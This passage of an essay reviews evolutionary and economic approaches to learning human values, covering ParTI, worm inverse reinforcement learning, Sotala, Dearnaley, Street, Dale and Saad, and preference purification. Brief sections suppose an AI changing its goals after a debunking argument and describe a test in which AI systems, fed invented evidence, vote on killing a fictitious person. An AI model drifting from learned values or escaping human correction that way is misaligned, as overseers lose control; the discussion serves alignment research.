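Sun and Zhang also analysed gene activity in 1,484 strains of yeast, each missing one gene. These strains had no chance to adapt to the loss, but the program still found a triangle, and its corners seemed to represent energy production, sugar metabolism and protein synthesis. It found nearly the same triangle in repeated measurements of a single normal strain.

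The ParTI team's reply, *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021), called the criticisms baseless and introduced a control that swaps traits only between closely related species. If family resemblance explains a triangle, the swapped data should fit it as well as the real data do. The real data fitted better for two disputed triangles, one for mammals' life histories (P = 0.024) and one for the shells of ammonites, an extinct group of sea animals (P = 0.012). Ammonites also refilled the same triangle after mass extinctions that only a few kinds of ammonite survived.

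For yeast, Adler and colleagues suggest that the repeated measurements took place in slightly different conditions, and that normal cells have evolved to respond to such differences. When they analysed only the 703 strains that clearly differed from normal yeast, the triangle disappeared (P = 0.64). They also say they published only results that held up under different ways of preparing the data.

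The reply makes some of the published triangles more credible, especially the ammonites'. But the original test is still flawed because it treats related species as independent, and the need for a new control partly supports that criticism. Researchers still use the approach. *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype that optimizes learning* applies it to people's brain activity. Using it to find the tasks behind human motives would require accounting for families, populations and shared cultures, which make people resemble each other without selection on the motive.

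### Inferring what worms want

Researchers can also check these methods on animals, by changing an animal's history or nervous system and seeing whether the inferred rewards change as they should. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, did this with the tiny worm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C, either with food or without it, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour.

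They described a worm's state by the temperature it felt and how fast that temperature was changing. Their model of its movement was

π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

Here p is the probability that the worm would move from state s to state s′ if it just kept going, and v is the value of s′, meaning the reward the worm can expect from there on minus a penalty for steering. Including p keeps the method from counting a worm's momentum as a preference.

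For worms raised with food, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C these worms favoured rising temperatures, and above it they favoured falling ones. Worms raised without food avoided 20°C and seemed to use only the temperature, not its rate of change.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then killed nerve cells called AFD, which were already known to respond to changes in temperature. Worms without them drifted towards the cold, and the inferred values no longer depended on how fast the temperature was changing. Killing two other kinds of cell, ASI and AWC, had little effect on the behaviour or the inferred values. This is good evidence that the method captured something real about how worms steer, but the check wasn't wholly independent, because knowledge of AFD had also guided the choice of what to include in the state.

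The evidence about what the worms want is weaker. The plates had no food on them, so the model could assign value only to temperatures. Yet worms raised at the same temperature sought or avoided it depending on whether they had eaten there. For the fed worms, 20°C was probably a sign of food, like the green water that attracts young penguins. An observer who had seen only fed worms might have concluded that they simply like 20°C. The experiment with starved worms corrected this, but it required researchers to control the animals' upbringing in a way they could not with people.

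### Evidence about human motives

Research on humans therefore has to rely on less direct evidence, and by-products can often account for the same findings.

| Evidence | Finding that would suggest an adaptation | How a by-product could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cultural | Nearly every society has the motive | People everywhere share the brain that produces it |
| Genetic | Selection spread gene variants that strengthen it | The variants spread because of another effect |
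| Comparative | Other species have it too | They inherited it along with the trait that causes it |
| Developmental | Children have it before they could have learned it | By-products can be inborn |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution* that selection against harmful genetic variants can also confound the signals that researchers take as evidence of selection for useful ones.

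Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes a standard that the biologists Baum and Donoghue proposed for weighing such evidence:

P(the trait evolves | selection for the role) / P(the trait evolves | no such selection)

The same kind of ratio applies to each finding about a motive. To use invented numbers, a motive might be universal with probability 0.9 if it were an adaptation and 0.75 if it were a by-product. Finding it everywhere would then multiply the odds of adaptation by only 1.2. If the corresponding probabilities of its appearing in infancy were 0.8 and 0.5, finding it there would multiply the odds by 1.6. Together, these findings would raise a 20% chance that the motive is an adaptation to about 32%. Even that estimate is too high, because inborn motives are likely to be universal, which makes the second finding partly redundant.

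Better evidence comes from cases where the two explanations make different predictions. Comparative evidence is much stronger if a motive evolved separately in several lineages that faced the same problem and is missing from close relatives that did not face it. It helps least with motives found only in humans, since these may have evolved just once.

Experiments can also distinguish a by-product from the adaptation that supposedly causes it. *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct* (Pietraszewski, 2021) addresses the hypothesis that people sort others by race only because they are tracking who is allied with whom. If so, they should sort by race less when race stops predicting alliances. There would be less reason to expect this if sorting by race had its own evolved mechanism. Such a test can support a by-product explanation directly, rather than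 only by eliminating adaptive explanations.

A statistical method helps when traits occur together. As Svensson (2023) recounts, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a way to measure selection on correlated traits in 1983. It relates individuals' reproductive success to several traits at once:

w = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

Here w is a person's number of children divided by the average, and z₁ and z₂ are how many standard deviations the person is from the average on two traits. Each b measures how strongly selection acts on one trait when the other stays the same. Suppose that sociable people have more children (b₂ = 0.2), that a love of singing has no effect of its own (b₁ = 0), and that the correlation between the two traits is 0.5. A researcher who measured only the love of singing would find that people one standard deviation above average on it have 10% more children than average. Measuring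 sociability as well would show that the love of singing has no effect of its own.

This kind of fact would help identify a by-product, but the method measures selection in the population under study, not in the ancestral environment. It can also give wrong results if nobody measured the trait that matters.

The evidence that selection favoured a motive for its effects is stronger for some human motives than for others. It is very strong for hunger and thirst. People share these with a vast range of animals, they depend on specialized machinery in the brain and body, and a person without them would soon be in danger. The evidence is also strong for sexual desire and attachment to one's children. For curiosity or the pursuit of status, researchers can point to similar behaviour in other species, but it is much harder to say which effects selection favoured, and harder still for disputed cases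 such as music. For the commuter's love of the river, a researcher could check whether people elsewhere enjoy looking at water and whether children do so early in life, but positive results would be likely even if selection had never favoured the pleasure.

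## Whether evolved motives are the values to be learned

Researchers who want to use evolution in value learning disagree about how closely a person's values depend on evolved motives. Suppose biologists could prove that selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed looking at water, so that the commuter's love of the river was an adaptation. A machine planning her drive would still have to decide whether being an adaptation makes that love one of her values, and whether it would stop being one if the biologists changed their minds.

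### Mammalian emotions as a first guess

A learner that infers values from behaviour has to start with some idea of what people might want. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) suggests basing that idea on emotions people share with other mammals, then refining it by observation. It divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part, it uses Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems in the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and panic and grief at separation.

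In their example, a household robot works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. A robot that expected people to form bonds of care would be less likely to do this, even before it had seen how the family treats the pet.

A good first guess also lets a robot learn from fewer observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man sits up all night with a sick dog, and that he is five times as likely to do this if he cares about the dog as if he doesn't. If the robot started with a 1% probability that he cares, it would need to observe three such nights to conclude that he probably does. If it started with 30%, one night would be enough.

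Sarma and Hay say explicitly that mammalian values are not the same as human values. This makes their proposal hard to refute, because observation can correct a wrong guess as long as the robot hasn't ruled out any possibilities. But when the possible motives lead to the same behaviour, as with the man who may want cake or merely lack self-control, observation can't correct the robot's first guess.

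The seven systems also leave much of what people value unspecified. Knowing that people have a care system doesn't reveal whom they care about, and although people mostly avoid fear, some pay to watch frightening films. Sarma and Hay hope that shared emotions will at least make conflicts easier to resolve. In their example, one friend wants to eat Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second really wants noodles, Thai food can satisfy both, because spice and noodles are compatible. Two people who both want to lead the same group also share a motive, but that doesn't resolve their conflict.

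### Values as learned expectations of reward

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives evolution a larger role, but places a person's values one step further from it. He starts from the difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning. Reward is what an agent gets at a particular moment, and value is how much reward it can expect from then on. In the simplest case, where state s always leads to state s′,

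V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′)

If a bakery is worth 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the street that leads to it is worth 9, even if nothing pleasant happens on the street.

Selection shapes what people find rewarding, as in Singh and colleagues' simulations, and each person then learns which situations lead to those rewards. Sotala defines human values as concepts that sum up situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those concepts for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores these values partly as feelings attached to concepts.

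Some of his evidence comes from rats, which normally dislike very salty tastes but begin to want salt when they are short of it, even before they have tasted it in that state. Fear also spreads as the formula would predict. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one.

On this account, the commuter could value the river because she spent happy summers beside one as a child. Selection would explain why she enjoyed the swimming and the company, but she need not have an adaptation for river views. By-products can therefore be values in Sotala's sense, which is a considerable advantage over a selection filter.

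Sotala also gives reasons not to equate values with choices. In one experiment, children had to point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would receive the one they didn't point to. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats anyway. A learner that equated their values with their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

Psychologists also distinguish wanting something from liking it, because different brain processes produce the two. Sotala concentrates on liking, since wanting something without liking it may be closer to a compulsion than to a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also acknowledges that his theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire not to want a drug.

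Another difficulty is that he expects some values to outlast the original reward, but an agent that kept learning would lower its estimate of a street's value once the bakery had closed. If the commuter still loves the river decades after her last swim, the theory needs to explain why this is a lasting value and not an estimate she has failed to update.

### Values as adaptations

The strongest of these proposals defines human values as adaptations. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) offers this definition as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks CEV is too vague to start a research programme from.

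He defines human values as the evolutionary adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Some serve an individual and their close relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to someone else. His examples also include flowers, seashores, honesty, beauty and temperatures around 75°F.

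Dearnaley doesn't expect these adaptations to rank every possible outcome. They give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. A utility function u is compatible with the ordering if

u(A) > u(B) whenever the ordering ranks A above B

Suppose people's evolved intuitions rank both a free society and a close-knit one above human extinction, but don't rank the two societies against each other. A machine could then use a utility function that favours either society, but not one that favours extinction.

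Dearnaley describes the unranked outcomes as good design choices that remain open. But many people have strong views about how much freedom to give up for a closer community and wouldn't consider the matter open. His definition aims at what humans share, but a machine that helps one person also needs to know what that person wants.

He also acknowledges that quite a lot of evolutionary psychology might consist of "plausible just-so-hypotheses". Finishing the project would mean more or less solving that field, and probably neurology and psychology too. His contribution is a clear definition of what a value learner should look for.

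A clear definition is useful only if it picks out the right things. Dearnaley's definition works like a selection filter, so it would exclude the love of beauty if biologists concluded that it was a by-product. In a reply to a commenter, he gives a better reason for planting flowers in cities, which is that people like them. He considers this a sufficient reason for an AI urban planner to respect, and it is sufficient whether or not anyone knows why people like flowers.

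### Tribes, disagreements and genes

A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that human values conflict, both within people and between them, so they can't determine what a machine should do. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values most people share. Where people disagree, it gives no answer unless the disagreement follows an evolved rule. For example, people who grew up in a threatened society might reliably care more about cohesion. The commenter thought politics showed that people divide roughly evenly over values they can't satisfy individually. If so, the definition would offer little guidance where a decision is most needed.

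The same commenter argued that reading values off evolutionary psychology would push a machine towards tribalism, since concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agreed that this would have been true on the savannah, but replied that in a connected world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species, and its pets, as one tribe. He argued that the old tendency to assume that tribes are small has become maladaptive. The commenter pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are at war now.

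Dearnaley's reply is a good argument for caring about strangers, but it relies on thinking about the consequences of war. If loyalty to a small group is the adaptation, then that loyalty is the value by his definition, and the reason for widening it has to come from elsewhere. He could say that the ability to reconsider one's loyalties is also an adaptation. That would explain why people can change their minds, but it wouldn't show which conclusion they should reach.

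Genetic differences between people create a further problem. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much the trait itself depends on genes. For example, genes build hands, but most differences in how many fingers people have come from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. If a value were highly heritable, people would differ genetically in how strongly they hold it, which would make it harder to speak of a single human adaptation. If its heritability were low, everyone might share the same adaptation, or the value might come entirely from culture.

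Dearnaley acknowledges that he hasn't said what a machine should do if a few per cent of people have genetic variants that give them different values. His definition could count those people as exceptions to human values, but a machine helping one of them would then work towards goals that person doesn't have.

He also uses mismatch to argue against extending moral concern to AI systems. In his view, people's feelings about fairness evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, so applying them to AI is a maladaptive mistake, and it could be fatal because people might give power to systems that don't share their goals. Another commenter replied that they care about the suffering of sentient beings whatever evolution favours, and that this doesn't commit them to taking such risks. Society could, for instance, keep a dangerous system in storage until it could treat the system well. The danger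 is a strong reason for caution because people want humanity to survive, whether or not the feeling is maladaptive.

### Does an evolutionary origin count against a value?

Dearnaley treats an evolutionary origin as what makes something a human value. Some philosophers have argued instead that an evolutionary origin is a reason to doubt a value. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives one of the best-known versions of this argument.

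Street begins by claiming that selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Ancestors who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People across cultures tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to have a simpler version of the second attitude, since they are drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them. She thinks selection acted on tendencies more basic than complete moral judgements, and that people later put these tendencies into words, questioned them and changed them through culture and reflection.

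Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. A realist has to explain how these independent truths relate to natural selection's influence on our values, and Street sees only two possible answers.

- If there is no relation, selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Most of their judgements about value are then probably wrong, unless they have been extraordinarily lucky.
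- If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize the truth about value. Street argues that this is poor science, because selection can explain why parents protect their children by the effect on survival alone.

Street concludes that realism is false. If what is valuable depends on people's own attitudes, there is no coincidence to explain, because selection helped to form those attitudes. Her argument therefore counts against realism more than against the values people hold.

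Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism against Street's dilemma by considering a particular claim about value. He argues that the realist can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced.

Street says her argument depends on evolutionary speculations being roughly right, and she warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Her first step is therefore much safer when applied to love of one's children than to a taste for river views.

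### A pill for liking trees

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains evolutionary debunking arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to these arguments, we likewise lose our reason to hold a belief when we learn that natural selection gave it to us.

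The example works because a belief can be wrong about the world. Suppose instead that the pill had made you like baobab trees. You might resent whoever gave it to you, but you would still enjoy looking at the trees, and learning about the pill wouldn't show that your enjoyment was mistaken. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining their origins, because people's attitudes determine what those rules are.

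IRL is meant to find out what a person wants, which is a fact about that person's mind. Dale and Saad think debunking arguments can be relevant to it because people can care about where their values came from, even if those values, like the commuter's love of the river, don't depend on any theory of objective value.

They imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would drop this belief on learning how it evolved. If what is right for this person depends on the views they would hold after fully informed reflection, then facts about evolution are evidence against the belief by the person's own standards. A machine that served considered preferences would need to take this into account. It would have no reason to do so for someone who learned the same facts and kept the belief.

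Dale and Saad also consider debunking arguments against particular attitudes. Some philosophers argue that people favour their own species because of tribal instincts, and that this origin discredits the preference. A machine trained to accept such arguments might also reject people's special concern for friends and family, which could have a similar origin. This is a serious objection to judging values by their history. If loyalty to a tribe and love for a friend grew from the same evolved tendency, that origin gives no reason to give up only the tribal loyalty. People usually reject tribal hatred because of the harm it does to others.

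The risk remains even if a machine has learned human values correctly, because it could later encounter a debunking argument and change its goals. Dale and Saad doubt that IRL could teach it how to respond, because experts disagree about which debunking arguments succeed, so there is no uncontroversial set of good examples to learn from. Dale and Saad recommend that a machine err on the side of changing too little, since updating on a bad argument might make a safe machine dangerous, while failing to update on a good one wouldn't. It should also be open to correction by human overseers.

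Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different philosophical outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. To test this, one could show three systems invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral truth. The systems would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The design assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, though Dale and Saad accept that it isn't in some situations, such as driving on a motorway. It also assumes that the systems won't all make the same mistake.

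### Reasons and origins

An explanation of why a person wants something may give the person's own reason or a cause they know nothing about. *Evolutionary Psychology*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a man and a woman who meet in a bar. He likes her clear complexion, which signalled fertility in the ancestral environment but here comes from makeup. She likes his confidence, which once went with the ability to provide for children. They use contraception and never see each other again, and neither has failed at anything they were trying to do.

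People's reasons for wanting things are much more useful to a value learner than the evolutionary origins of those wants. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people's values form a hierarchy: they want some things because they expect them to lead to other things they want. This lets us predict preferences we have never observed. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten his health.

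De Font-Reaulx complains that IRL usually loses this structure. When a woman called Miriam gets vaccinated against flu, an IRL learner might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then miss that she wants to avoid flu, and couldn't predict what else she would do to avoid it. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs.

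The complaint is somewhat too strong. The Q in the Boltzmann formula already includes later rewards, so a learner that knew about flu and about Miriam's beliefs could infer that she wants to stay well. But a reward for being vaccinated and a reward for staying well could produce the same behaviour in any one setting. To tell them apart, the learner would probably need Miriam to say which she wanted, or to turn down a vaccine she knew didn't work.

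The evolutionary explanation of a desire isn't necessarily part of a person's hierarchy of values. Miriam wants the vaccine as a means to staying well, but the woman with the soda may want sweetness for its own sake. The old link between sweetness and nourishment belongs in her hierarchy only if she believes in it.

### Whether to honour a taste for sugar

Dearnaley expects a machine that had learned about human evolution to consider what to do about people's harmful love of sugar. The machine could satisfy the tastes people have, or the tastes they would have if selection had fitted them perfectly to the modern world. It could also look for a compromise, or develop better drugs to control appetite.

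Serving the tastes people would have if they were fully adapted is more attractive for sugar than for family size. In Goodman and colleagues' Swedish data, people with more children had higher long-term fitness, so a population adapted to those conditions would probably want larger families. Few couples who are happy with two children would want a machine to act on that preference. A theory of error based on mismatch can show where a motive no longer raises fitness, but a person may not want to correct the mismatch.

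Dearnaley agrees that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle the sugar question and looks instead at what societies do. They mostly let people do as they like when little is at stake, and add warning labels, nudges and social pressure as the stakes rise. He observes that most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. Where no easy fix exists, he would have the machine discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is close to CEV. He adds "and also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. When a commenter said that this extended CEV instead of replacing it, Dearnaley conceded that his title was an oversimplification.

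De Font-Reaulx's formula shows how better information could settle some cases without reference to fitness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman values the pleasure of a lifelong soda habit at 3 and developing diabetes at −50. She believes the habit raises her risk of diabetes by 1 percentage point, but it actually raises it by 10.

| | Pleasure | Effect of the added risk | Total value of the habit |
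|---|---|---|---|
| With her present belief | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| With an accurate belief | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| With an accurate belief, if diabetes were worth −20 to her | 3 | −2 | 1 |

In the first two rows, she drinks soda because she is mistaken about the risk, and a machine could help her by telling her the truth. In the last row, she knows the risk and still thinks the soda is worth it. Her taste for sugar has the same evolutionary history in every row.

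De Font-Reaulx raises the same issue with the example of a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe smoking is nearly harmless. He leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke. Telling the smoker the facts seems clearly better than silently supplying or hiding cigarettes, because the smoker can then decide.

The harder case is a woman who believes the facts about soda, wants to stop drinking it and carries on. Sotala's distinction between wanting and liking may help here. If she no longer enjoys soda but still craves it, a machine has some reason to favor her wish to stop. If she enjoys it and also wishes she didn't drink it, she has two real desires, and it isn't obvious that a machine should serve the one she expresses in calmer moments. An evolutionary account of sweetness would apply equally to both cases.

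### The rational agent inside

The soda calculation corrected a false belief and assumed that everything else about the woman would stay the same. Economists who study human error often do something similar. Traditional economic theory takes people's preferences to be stable and counts them as better off when they get what they prefer. Experiments show, however, that choices change with circumstances that seem irrelevant. Economists often treat these changes as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

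Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the shell distorts what the inner agent wants, and the economist's job is to remove the distortion. A value learner that divides a person into a reward function and a faulty planner relies on a very similar model of people.

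Suppose the man in the canteen takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or salad. He isn't misinformed about either food, and he makes no error of logic. With unlimited time and intelligence, he could work out every consequence of eating each one, but he might still want cake more when he saw it first. Correct reasoning would reveal a stable preference only if he already had one.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* examines this problem with a set of axioms. One requires the preferences that count towards a person's welfare to be the same in every context. Another, consumer sovereignty, gives authority to the person's own choices. The two conflict in the case of the man in the canteen. If his choices have authority, his preference between cake and salad changes from day to day only because the layout of the counter does. If his true preference is the same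 every day, some of his choices are wrong, and the choices don't show which.

This critique is a strong objection to the idea that every person has a complete and consistent set of underlying preferences. It is weaker when someone makes an identifiable mistake. If Miriam accidentally picks up an expired vaccine, we can tell that she wanted one that works without imagining a perfectly rational Miriam.

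*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for better-considered preferences by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how well a person reasons. Structural rationality, as philosophers normally use the term, concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together, and the paper argues that it can support the approach without any inner rational agent. An adviser could point out conflicts among a person's attitudes and help them look for a consistent set, without asking what a hidden part of them wants.

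That is a better description of how friends give advice, but the man could usually remove the conflict in more than one way. He could give up cake or stop wishing that he ate salad. Sotala expects that when people work through such conflicts, the order in which they consider them may affect the outcome. A machine that helped the man reflect might therefore influence his answer by which question it asked first.
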